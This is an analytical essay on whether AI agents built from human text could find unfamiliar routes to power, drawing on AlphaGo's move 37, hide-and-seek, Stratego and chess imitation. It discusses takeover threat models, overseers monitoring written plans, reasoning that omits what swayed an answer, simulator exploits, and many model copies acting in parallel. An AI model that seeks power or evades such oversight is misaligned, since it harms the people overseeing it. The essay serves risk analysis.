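# Can an AI limited to human-named strategies find new routes to power?

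## The claim that human-named strategies limit an AI

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, nearly all of it written by people. Developers turn such a model into an agent with a program that calls the model repeatedly and carries out the actions in its answers, such as running code or sending messages. AI safety researchers worry that such an agent could one day take power against the wishes of the people who deployed it. Because its plans come from a model of human writing, one might expect them to consist of strategies that people already know and have some practice in spotting and stopping, such as bribery or phishing. How reassuring this is depends on what counts as a known strategy, and on what an AI can do with strategies that people have described but cannot carry out themselves.

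In this debate, power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever one's goals are. Money and control over many computers both give power in this sense. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a Go program's policy assigns a probability to every legal move on the current board. Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. The trainers decide what earns reward and the system tries things out, so nobody needs to show it the winning action beforehand. Authors who worry about unfamiliar strategies therefore usually have reinforcement learning in mind.

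### Plans written in sentences

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that some AI systems would behave in ways people can understand. They discuss language agents, which combine a language model with one or more files of ordinary sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The agent uses the model to summarise what it observes and stores the summary as a belief. It then calls the model again to make a plan from its stored beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues described in 2023. One simulated resident, Sam Moore, started a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it persuading his neighbours to vote for him. By evening the whole town was discussing his chances. An observer can understand Sam's behaviour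 as they would a person's: he wants office, believes that his neighbours vote, and so talks to them.

Systems that learn by reinforcement alone are harder to follow. In an experiment that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite, Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also point to move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match and which live commentators thought was a mistake. They worry about such behavior because people cannot easily predict it, and because a system that decides very differently from people might use "unfamiliar policies" to defeat humans.

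They put numbers on the benefit of written plans. Carlsmith (2021) had estimated the chance that AI escapes human control with catastrophic results, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence, as a product of four conditional probabilities:

- 0.4 that systems unlikely to seek power are much harder to build than equally capable systems without that safeguard;
- 0.65 that some systems then meet inputs that set off power-seeking;
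- 0.4 that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity;
- 0.95 that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The product is about 10%. In their bolder estimate for language agents, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide both of the 0.4 figures by ten and halve the 0.65, which lowers the product to about 0.05%. With more modest reductions, they get 1.9%. The lower chance of permanent disempowerment depends directly on the written plans, because overseers, or weaker AI systems working for them, could read the plans and disable an agent that meant to seek power.

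If this argument succeeds, it shows that the plan is legible, meaning that a person can read it and see the agent's reasons for it. The plan could still be one that no person had thought of before. Readers of a detective story can follow the murderer's scheme when it is explained on the last page, even though few of them predicted it.

Written plans also help only if they match what the system does. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes wrote reasoning that never mentioned the bias in the prompt that had swayed their answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that a language agent's prompts would not contain such biases, and that they had failed to reproduce the effect with the newer GPT-4.

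The argument covers only some AI agents. In a discussion of *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter expected developers to train models specifically to act as agents, using reinforcement learning in which human judgements supply the reward. Kirk-Giannini replied that such a system, operating on its own, is "quite different from a language agent", and that the paper had only identified one architecture with better safety properties. The commenter thought agents trained with reinforcement learning would probably be more useful and more profitable. Developers have since made reinforcement learning on agent tasks routine, so the commenter's doubt applies to the leading agents of 2026, even though those agents still do much of their planning in words.

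### Missing concepts

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also published the argument as a forum post, where a commenter asked what would happen if the world changed and the underlying model lacked a concept or way of thinking that it needed. People might have to invent the concept, write about it at length and then retrain the model on what they wrote, which the commenter suspected would be too slow to compete with other kinds of AI. The reply in the thread was that new concepts arrive slowly anyway, so retraining could keep pace. New facts seemed the harder problem, and the reply suggested that perhaps a web browser would supply them. This is a fair answer as long as people invent the concepts. It is weaker if AI systems do a large share of the research, since concepts might then arrive much faster.

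In the published paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a more general form of the worry, that a model that learned from human text might plan well only where that text describes effective human action in comparable situations. This is close to the claim that human-named strategies limit an AI. They respond with an extreme case in which a language agent, mining the deep seabed with a submersible and out of contact with its overseers, finds an unknown form of life that behaves intelligently and that the mining harms. They see no obstacle in principle to the agent thinking about these creatures, because image software can already pick out arbitrary objects and the agent could reason about the creatures under a description such as "new lifeform". They concede a real danger that the agent would go on mining, though they think a human operator might do the same. They also expect the agent's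 behavior to remain interpretable, because it would still write out its reasons.

The answer supports the agent's competence, but it also weakens the claim that the agent's strategies are strongly limited. An agent that can make up a description for something nobody has described, and plan around it, can presumably form plans that nobody has written down. Part of the worry remains, because "new lifeform" is a label, and having a concept takes more than that. Someone who has never studied mechanics can repeat the words "angular momentum" without being able to say why a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms. Whether a language model can acquire a concept in that fuller sense, with no human text to learn it from, is an empirical question that a thought experiment about a submersible cannot settle.

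### Three readings of the limit

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "limited to human-named strategies", which people can read in at least three ways. Two terms help separate these readings. A *named step* is an action or tactic that people have already described and named, such as a phishing email. A *documented plan* is a whole sequence of steps that people have already carried out or written down.

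On the documented-plan reading, the AI can only follow sequences already on record. On the named-step reading, each step must have a name, but the AI may put the steps in an order that nobody has recorded. On the describable-plan reading, the AI can follow any plan that someone could put into words.

The documented-plan reading is very strict. If it held, a defender could in principle list every plan the AI might try and prepare for each. But it would also rule out most of what people do in ordinary life. Canvassing is well documented, yet nobody had ever canvassed Sam Moore's neighbours in his order, with his arguments. His day counts as a documented plan only if it is described coarsely, as "canvassing", and almost any plan would count if described coarsely enough. "Gain the confidence of officials, then exploit it" is documented too, but a defender would learn next to nothing from it about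 which officials or when. If plans are described in enough detail to help a defender, changing one step in the middle of a documented plan already produces an undocumented one.

The describable-plan reading excludes almost nothing, because coordinates can describe any move on a Go board, including move 37, and the text of a program describes what the program does. People can also coin words they lack, and *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) recommends doing so for the concepts inside AI systems. Chess players developed words such as "fork" and "pin" through many shared games and long discussion. According to the paper, people who want to understand AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, will have to build up a vocabulary in the same way. As the stock of names grows, a tactic that has no name when an AI uses it in January may have one by June. Whether a step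 was named therefore has to be judged by the names that existed before the AI used it.

That leaves only the named-step reading worth testing. How much it limits an AI depends partly on how many useful sequences the named steps can form and on whether a step has the same effect when an AI carries it out as when a human does.

### How much room composition leaves

Composition means joining steps so that the result of one becomes the starting point of the next. For example, a stolen password opens a mailbox, and the mailbox shows who approves payments. An agent that knows a thousand named steps, and can repeat them, can form 1,000⁶ = 10¹⁸ six-step sequences. A computer examining a billion sequences every second would need about 32 years to examine them all. Even if people had documented a billion six-step plans, those would be only one in a billion of the possible sequences.

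Most of the sequences are useless. Often a step needs access that the previous step does not provide, and many sequences that can be carried out achieve nothing. Suppose that only one in a trillion works. A million working plans remain, but an agent drawing sequences at random would go through about a trillion before finding one. The count therefore shows that there is room for undocumented plans, but not whether anyone can find them. Gwern's essay *AI Daydreaming* addresses the same problem for ideas. It proposes a background process that keeps drawing pairs of concepts from memory. A generator looks for non-obvious links between them, a critic discards the poor ones, and the good ones go back into memory for use in later pairs. Gwern expects few truly novel links for the effort and calls this overhead a "daydreaming tax".

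Drawing at random is the worst case. An agent with some sense of which step suits which situation can discard most sequences after a step or two. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and Gupta, 2023) offered early evidence that language models can combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. Its test requires a model to write text that combines a chosen set of *k* skills. The number of possible sets grows like *N*ᵏ, where *N* is the number of skills to choose from, so even for modest *k* a model will very probably have to write something quite unlike any text it learned from. GPT-4 did reasonably well at *k* = 5, and Yu and colleagues calculated that this points to combinations it had not seen in training. Showing five skills in a piece of writing is much easier than taking five steps against people who resist, since no skill in the text has to succeed before the next can begin. But the result is still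 evidence against the documented-plan reading as a description of what language models do.

Rubik's cube is an exact example because mathematicians know every position that its named moves can reach. A solver can turn each of the six faces a quarter-turn clockwise, a quarter-turn anticlockwise or a half-turn, which gives 18 moves, each with a standard symbol. These moves can reach all of the cube's roughly 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. In *God's Number is 20*, Rokicki, Kociemba, Davidson and colleagues reported a proof from July 2010 that no position needs more than twenty moves to solve. The computation took about 35 years of processor time, spread across many computers at Google.

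Each of those short solutions is a sequence of moves that any child with a cube can make, but solvers didn't know which sequences to use. The methods people can memorise typically take more than forty moves, and in 1981 the best proven upper limit for solving any position was 52.

The cube also shows why counting sequences overstates the number of different results. There are 18 × 18 = 324 sequences of two moves, but only 243 positions lie exactly two moves from the solved cube. The count is lower because two turns of the same face amount to one turn or none, and turns of opposite faces give the same result in either order.

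The 52-move guarantee came from the mathematician Morwen Thistlethwaite, whose 1981 notes appear in *Thistlethwaite's 52-move algorithm*. His method solves the cube in four stages. Each stage permits fewer kinds of turn than the one before, so fewer positions can be reached.

| Turns allowed | Positions within reach |
|---|---|
| Quarter-turns and half-turns of every face | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Top and bottom faces: half-turns only | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ |
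| Top, bottom, front and back faces: half-turns only | 1.95 × 10¹⁰ |
| All faces: half-turns only | 663,552 |

Half-turns alone reach about one in 65 trillion positions of a Rubik's Cube, however long the sequence. A half-turn leaves a sticker on its own face or moves it to the opposite face, so half-turns can never move it to a neighbouring face. The size of the vocabulary has little to do with this limit. There are six half-turns, one for each face, and also six clockwise quarter-turns, but the quarter-turns reach every position because two of the same face make a half-turn and three make an anticlockwise quarter-turn.

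Restricting an agent to named steps can cripple it or not limit it at all, depending on the steps. The named steps open to an agent in the world include writing a program, hiring someone and running an experiment. These resemble quarter-turns more than half-turns, since each can lead to an enormous range of results. But planning is easier on the cube than in the world, because the cube's moves never fail, a solver can undo any of them, and nobody is trying to prevent a solution. Someone who wanted power would have to get past people who can block a step, or who notice it and change their defences before the next one.

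### New arrangement, new scale, new step

When an AI does something people had not done before, the action may be new in one or more of three ways.

A *new arrangement* consists of named steps in an order, place or combination that nobody had documented. The twenty-move cube solutions were new arrangements when computers first produced them.

*New scale* means that a named step or documented plan works differently because an AI does it faster, in parallel or through copies. For example, talking a neighbour into a vote is an old tactic, but one person can have only so many conversations in a day. Ten thousand instances of one model could hold ten thousand conversations in the same hour and pool what they learned. Each conversation might look ordinary to the person having it.

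A *new step* is an action or idea that nobody had named or described before. This is the hardest kind of novelty to establish, because someone may have described the step somewhere nobody has looked.

Whether a strategy contains a new step or only a new arrangement of known steps depends on the level of description. Phishing is an arrangement of smaller steps, such as imitating a trusted sender and building a false login page, but it became a single named step because people kept encountering it. At a much lower level, every program is a sequence of named machine instructions, so no attack on a computer could contain a new step. A sensible level is the one at which practitioners already talk. Go players talk about shapes and attacks, and security engineers talk about techniques.

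Written plans can also hide a new step. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to struggle with tasks that call for know-how or experiment, and they suggest adding modules that learn narrow skills by reinforcement. Such a hybrid's plan might list the step "open the valve" while the module opened it in a way nobody had described, and an overseer who read only the plan would miss the new method.

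An affordance is something that a situation allows an actor to do. An *AI-specific affordance* is something an AI can do that a human cannot, above all copying itself and running many instances at once. Humans can name such an action without being able to do it. Computer scientists wrote about self-copying programs decades before the first large language model, so "make a copy of yourself" is a named step that no person can take. An AI that used only named steps could therefore still act in ways that no human can. This matters for arguments that many copies could take power and for proposals to keep a model's behaviour close to that of people.

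Five questions apply to any case in which an AI seems to have found a route that people had missed:

1. Which steps were available to the system? A Go program can place a stone or pass, while an agent with internet access can do a great deal more.
2. Which of those steps had names before the system used them?
3. What was new: the arrangement, the scale, a step, or nothing at all?
4. How did the system find it? It might have searched through possibilities, learned from reward, recalled something from its training text or followed a person's instructions.
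5. Did the outcome depend on an AI-specific affordance, or could a skilled human team with the same tools and enough time have produced it?

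## How AlphaGo found move 37

On 10 March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, played the second of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles. In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. A stone stays where it is placed unless the opponent captures it by surrounding it completely. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo played Black. It placed its nineteenth stone, the 37th move of the game, on the right side of the board, on the fifth line from the edge.

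Michael Redmond, an American professional commentating live, put the stone on his demonstration board, then removed it because he thought he had the wrong point. Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply. He resigned after 211 moves and went on to lose the match 4–1. Google DeepMind's page *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

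The same page overstates the move's importance by calling it pivotal. Go programs much stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo rate move 37 as good but roughly level with a few alternatives, and their estimate of Black's chances barely changes over that move and the next two or three. Lee's reply was also sound. The move matters here because AlphaGo, which began by learning to imitate human players, played it even though its own model of human play rated it as extremely unlikely.

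### A familiar shape in an odd place

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a type of move every serious Go player knows. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre. It threatens to press the enemy stone down towards the edge. The opponent usually answers by pushing along underneath, which gives the player who made the shoulder hit a wall of stones facing the centre and gives the opponent the points between their own stones and the edge.

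Whether the trade is fair depends on how far from the edge it happens. Baker and Hui (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, quote a saying among Go players that the fourth line brings influence (the effect of stones on the empty area around them) and the third line territory, but the second line only defeat. A typical shoulder hit is on the fourth line and presses a stone on the third. Each stone the opponent then pushes along the third line gains the two points between it and the edge. AlphaGo played on the fifth line against a stone on the fourth, so each push would gain three points. By conventional reckoning, AlphaGo was giving its opponent half as much territory again in exchange for a wall in the centre, and nobody could be sure what the wall was worth until dozens of moves later.

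We can therefore call move 37 a new arrangement of two things players already had names for, the shoulder hit and the fifth line. Redmond could have described the move in those terms, and he objected to where the stone went. Even the arrangement may not have been new, since one of the many recorded professional games may well contain a fifth-line shoulder hit in a similar position.

One can also call move 37 a new step. Go players define their tactics partly by purpose, and the purpose of a shoulder hit is to keep the opponent low. A stone that invites the opponent to take territory along the fourth line has a different purpose, just as sacrificing a queen to force checkmate in chess differs from losing it by accident. On this view, the move shares a name with other shoulder hits but rests on a new idea, that in this position the centre was worth more than the larger strip of territory.

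The first reading better fits the level at which Go players talk, and it identifies the surprise more precisely. The commentators knew the option but misjudged how good it was. Restricting AlphaGo to moves with established names would not have ruled out move 37, because such a restriction limits which moves a player may make but not how the player values them.

### Where the move came from

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played Lee five months later worked similarly.

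DeepMind began by training a policy network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. On positions it had not seen before, its top prediction matched the human's move 57% of the time.

The next stage was self-play, a form of reinforcement learning. A copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This stage used no human games, and the only reward was for winning. The improved copy beat the original imitator in more than 80% of their games.

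Self-play also supplied the training data for a value network, which estimates from a position who will win, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Silver and colleagues first tried training it on complete human games, but it memorised the results because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone. They then generated more than 30 million new games. In each game, the network that imitated humans played the opening moves, the program then played one legal move at random, and the improved network played the rest. Only the position just after the random move went into the training data.

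AlphaGo's 2015 value network learned from millions of positions that came right after a random move, together with each game's eventual result. This helps to explain how AlphaGo could assess moves that people avoid. A value network trained only on human games would have had little evidence about what happens after a strange move. Most of the random moves must have been bad, but no assumption that they were bad was built into the training.

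During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search. It explored thousands of possible continuations, one at a time. When it reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game from there to the end. It then used that average to update the value of every move leading to the position. When time ran out, it played the move the search had visited most often.

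The policy network that imitated human players guided AlphaGo's search better than the stronger, self-taught one. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo therefore looked first at the moves a human would probably consider, and judged them largely by what it had learned from playing itself.

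### How an unlikely move gets a hearing

At each point in the search, AlphaGo followed the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

*Q* is the average result so far of the continuations that begin with this move, on the scale from −1 to +1. *P* is the probability that the human-trained policy network assigned to the move. "Total visits" counts how often the search has explored any move from the current position, and "visits" counts how often it has explored this one. The constant *c*, which DeepMind set to 5 for the Fan Hui match, controls how much the search favours neglected moves. Everything after *Q* is a bonus that is large for moves humans would probably play, grows slowly as the search goes on, and shrinks each time the search tries the move.

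Suppose *P* is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, and the search has made 100,000 visits without trying the move. The square root of 100,000 is about 316, so the bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × 316, or about 0.16. The scale from −1 to +1 covers winning chances from 0% to 100%, so this bonus equals about eight percentage points.

Suppose that the best other move has a steady score of 0.15, and that an untried move counts as 0 before its bonus. The search first visits the unlikely move after just over 90,000 visits in total, and that visit halves the move's bonus to 0.08. If the evaluation is 0.20, the move's total is 0.28, and the search returns to it at once. After ten visits the bonus is down to about 0.01, but the move still scores 0.21, and the search keeps visiting it as long as the evaluations stay about that high. If the first evaluation is 0 instead, the total is only 0.08, and the search doesn't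 try the move again until it has made about 360,000 visits in total.

The human-trained network therefore delays the search of an unlikely move but doesn't prevent it. In the same example, a move with a probability of 1% would get its first visit after about nine visits to the others, because making a move a hundred times less likely multiplies the wait by ten thousand. But the network gives every legal move a probability above zero, so a long enough search will reach all of them. After a move has had a few visits, the network's probability has almost no effect on its score. To restrict the search to moves humans would consider, DeepMind would have had to set the probability of unusual moves to exactly zero, which would keep their bonus at zero however long the search ran.

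In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, the blogger katbailey (2017) uses this rule to argue that move 37 needed a very high *Q* to overcome its tiny *P*. The fast simulated games followed a policy that had learned from human moves, so katbailey concludes that the high estimate must have come from the value network, and hence from self-play. The move did need a very high *Q*, but the conclusion about its source, though likely, doesn't quite follow. The fast simulations could have supplied some of the support, because a simulated game that starts after move 37 can end in a win for Black even if both sides play like ordinary humans from then on. The result depends on the stones on the board, not on whether a human would have put them there.

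katbailey also points out that chance played a part. Another AlphaGo, trained in the same way on the same games, might never have met similar positions in self-play and so might never have learned to value them.

### What "one in ten thousand" measured

In a blog post after the match, Google reported that, based on DeepMind's data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. This number was an estimate from the policy network, the part of AlphaGo that imitated human players, not a count from human games in which the position arose.

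With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, so a player choosing one at random would have picked move 37 about once in 325 tries. The network's estimate of one in ten thousand was about thirty times lower. But a position contains many unlikely moves, and people sometimes play one of them. Across 325 points, moves rated at one in ten thousand or less have a combined probability of at most 3.25%. So if the network's estimates were accurate, a human who made a hundred moves in a game could play as many as three that it rated this low.

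The Google post gives the same one-in-ten-thousand odds for Lee's move 78 in game four, the only game he won, so the figure doesn't distinguish machine play from human play. It measures how unlikely a move is under a model of strong online players, and most moves with odds that low are bad.

The rating also depends on the model. KataGo, a later program that learned mainly from self-play, gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before it searches. The move is an obvious candidate for a network with that training, which doesn't need the deep search that AlphaGo needed to overcome the move's low human rating.

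Lee could have played move 37 himself, since anyone can put a stone on the fifth line. Finding good reasons to play it was harder. AlphaGo's discovery depended on data from more games than a person could play in many lifetimes.

### Openings without human teachers

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. AlphaGo had learned from people before it played itself, so one could argue that its discoveries were variations on human play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, knew only the rules, and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

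Go players have names and textbook continuations for many corner opening sequences, known as joseki. AlphaGo Zero discovered several of these by playing against itself, and at different stages of training it played some of them more than any other corner sequence. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play, in which a player enters an opponent's corner on the point three lines from each edge. Later in training, it replaced the version professionals knew with a new variation.

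AlphaGo Zero also learned most of the general ideas that human players have names for, such as territory, influence and fighting for the initiative, but in an unusual order. It learned about ladders surprisingly late, although human beginners learn about them very early. In a ladder, one player chases a group across the board by repeatedly threatening to capture it.

The self-taught system rediscovered a good deal of human Go knowledge without having access to it, which suggests that this knowledge reflects the game itself. The results also suggest that centuries of play had left people with habits that were good but not the best available. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to copy human games, without self-play. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught system was beating it within 24 hours of training.

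The new corner play was often close to the old. Baker and Hui show how an earlier version of AlphaGo changed the 3-3 invasion. Players had long considered the textbook sequence unsuitable for the opening because it gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo played the invasion early and left out some of the usual exchanges at the end, which kept the corner territory, gave away less influence and left the corner to be finished later. All the moves it played were in the textbooks, so this is a clear case of a new arrangement of known moves. Professionals could copy it as soon as they saw it, and at least one had tried it in an official game by April 2017.

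### Hide-and-seek

Go allows only one kind of action, placing a stone. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested self-play in a setting with several kinds of action. Two teams of simulated figures, hiders and seekers, played in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The figures could move, turn, grab an object and lock it so that the other team could not move it. The hiders earned a reward when none of them was in a seeker's line of sight, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers had to stand still at the start of each round, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither team earned a reward for using the objects.

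Over hundreds of millions of rounds, each team found answers to the other's latest strategy:

| Rounds played, roughly | Strategy |
|---|---|
| Up to 25 million | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the shelters and climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away before the seekers can move |
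| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| 460 million | Hiders lock the boxes as well before building |

The researchers had expected the contest to end when the hiders locked the ramps. They had not foreseen that seekers would ride on boxes, which OpenAI called box surfing. Box surfing worked because a quirk in the simulation let figures move by applying a force to themselves even when they were not on the floor. A seeker on top of a box could therefore grab it and move, taking the box along.

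Other surprises came from the simulated physics. Some hiders learned to remove ramps from the game by pushing them out through the walls. Some seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally ran away with a box and never returned.

The designers had written and named every action in the game. Box surfing is a new combination of climbing, grabbing and moving, but the list of actions would not have helped anyone predict it. To predict it, the designers would have needed to know that "move" still worked on top of a box, a property they had built into the simulation without noticing. People who restrict an AI to named steps face the same problem, because they may know what a step is for without knowing everything it can do.

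### Bluffing in Stratego

Both players in Go can see the whole board, whereas someone who wants power in the real world has to act on incomplete information and may gain from misleading others. The board game Stratego has both features. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag, bombs and soldiers of different ranks, and tries to capture the other's flag. A player learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many for the methods that had beaten professionals at poker.

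In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) presented Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego entirely through self-play. Early in training they penalised it heavily for straying far from random play, and they relaxed the penalty as the program got stronger. This kept it from settling too soon on a few habits that an opponent could exploit. Before each move, a separate network generates plausible arrangements of the enemy's hidden pieces. Ataraxos simulates each candidate move against these arrangements, raises the probability of those that did well, and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

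In July 2025 the Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The series lasted three weeks so that Niemeijer could look for weaknesses between games, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. At the world championship a few weeks later, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. *Nature* published the work in October 2026. An earlier DeepMind program, DeepNash, had reached expert level but had not overtaken the best humans, and it would cost millions of dollars to train. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) puts the cost of training Ataraxos at under $8,000.

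Ataraxos played differently from people, in ways that recall move 37. According to Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026), it used some popular bluffs less often than humans do, took risks that experienced players usually avoid, and held on to pieces that people tend to sacrifice earlier. Gabriele Farina, one of its developers, told reporters that a person may become alarmed when their most valuable piece is exposed. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) quotes him as saying that the program doesn't overcorrect or give away its secrets. Stratego players already knew how to bluff, take risks and save pieces for later, but Ataraxos beat the best of them by doing these things at different moments and in different proportions.

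*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result in an online war game that also hides information and in which players don't take turns. After a week of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

### Where self-play fails

Self-play can also miss a strategy that people have known for more than a century. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The mathematician Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901. The player writes the size of each heap as a sum of different powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and always leaves a position in which each power appears an even number of times. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the sums are 2 + 1, 4, and 4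 + 1. The 2 appears only once, so the winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games: A Challenge for Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs in the style of AlphaGo Zero to play Nim. The programs learned well with five heaps, much more slowly with six, and made almost no progress with seven. Nim has far simpler rules than Go, but its positions are harder to judge by resemblance. The same player is usually ahead on two Go boards that look almost the same, whereas removing a single counter in Nim can turn a won position into a lost one. A network trained on many similar Nim positions therefore still predicts the winner poorly. Self-play improves a system when its initial estimates of value are somewhat accurate, and in large games of Nim they are hardly better than guesses.

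Even in Go, self-play leaves gaps in what a program learns, because a system that practises only against itself gets little experience of situations that neither side creates. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) describes how people found ways of playing that easily beat a strong Go program but would lose to a relative newcomer.

The successes also depended on conditions that most human affairs lack. The rules of Go are exact, so a simulated game is as good as a real one. Each game ends with a clear winner, so the reward never depends on anyone's opinion. Simulated games are also very fast to play, and AlphaGo Zero played about 19 per second for three days. Sokota and colleagues therefore limit their hopes for Ataraxos to problems for which someone can build "fast, accurate simulators".

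Some ways of gaining power come much closer to these conditions than others. An AI can practise breaking into a copy of a computer system, see immediately whether it succeeded, then reset the copy and try again as many times as its developers will pay for. There is no such copy of a government to practise on. A simulated minister may be useful for rehearsing an argument, but nobody knows how closely the real minister will behave like the simulation, and the real minister will remember a failed attempt.

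## A chess model that learned only from human games

Most human activities have no simulator, but people leave records of what they did. Language models begin by learning to imitate such records, as AlphaGo's first policy network did. Chess is a convenient place to test whether an imitator can do better than the people it copies, because ratings measure how well each player plays.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks, named ChessFormer, on the text of games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each network learned only from players rated below a cap. With caps of 1000 and 1300, the networks played at a rating of around 1500, better than anyone they had learned from. With a cap of 1500, the network played only about as well as the players it learned from. An average player is rated around 1500, and the usual rating formula predicts that such a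 player would take about 95% of the points against someone rated 1000.

ChessFormer learned from games written as strings of characters, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", with the result at the end. It was not given the rules, a picture of the board, the players' ratings or any judgement of whether a move was good. To measure its strength, Zhang and colleagues had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels. They counted a game as lost if ChessFormer failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

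### Playing the most popular move

The networks beat their sources only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of a move. ChessFormer gives every possible continuation a probability, and the simplest way to play is to draw one at random, so that the network plays a 12% move 12% of the time. Low-temperature sampling adds two steps before the draw:

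1. Raise every probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature.
2. Divide each result by the total of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 100% again.

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the first step squares each probability, which shrinks small ones much more than large ones. At 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, the network almost always takes its most probable option.

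Suppose five weak players face the same position, in which only one move saves the queen. Each player finds it 40% of the time and otherwise plays one particular wrong move, which is different for each player. A network that imitates all five equally gives the right move a probability of 40% and each of the five wrong moves 60% ÷ 5 = 12%.

| Temperature | Right move | Each of the five mistakes |
|---|---|---|
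| 1 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 6% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 0.8% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, the imitator is no better than the players. Close to 0, it always saves the queen, although each of the players usually loses it. The improvement depends on training on a mix of players. If the network had learned from only one of them, a low temperature would have made it play that person's most common mistake every time. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, compare the method to a beginner who plays whatever move an auditorium full of 1000-rated players shouts loudest.

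Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 never beats its best source if each source is equally likely to have supplied the move in every situation. Such an imitator plays as if it picked one of its sources at random for each move. Its average score is therefore the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best source's score.

In positions from 100 games played by the network with the 1000 cap, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by about two percentage points per move on average. In some positions the gain exceeded five points. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that the network avoids some of those blunders.

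### Fewer mistakes, same ideas

Lowering the temperature never changes the ranking of moves by probability. If people play one move more often than another, so does the imitator, at every temperature. It can play a good game that nobody has played before, but it builds that game from moves people already favoured.

Lowering the temperature makes rare moves even rarer. At a temperature of 1, a move with a probability of 20% is 2,000 times as likely as move 37, which had a probability of one in ten thousand. At 0.5, it is 4 million times as likely. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as "just denoising of errors" and not as evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond human experts.

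Removing errors can still matter a lot for long plans. If a person carries out each step of a ten-step plan correctly 70% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A documented plan that nearly always fails when people carry it out could become dependable without any new ideas.

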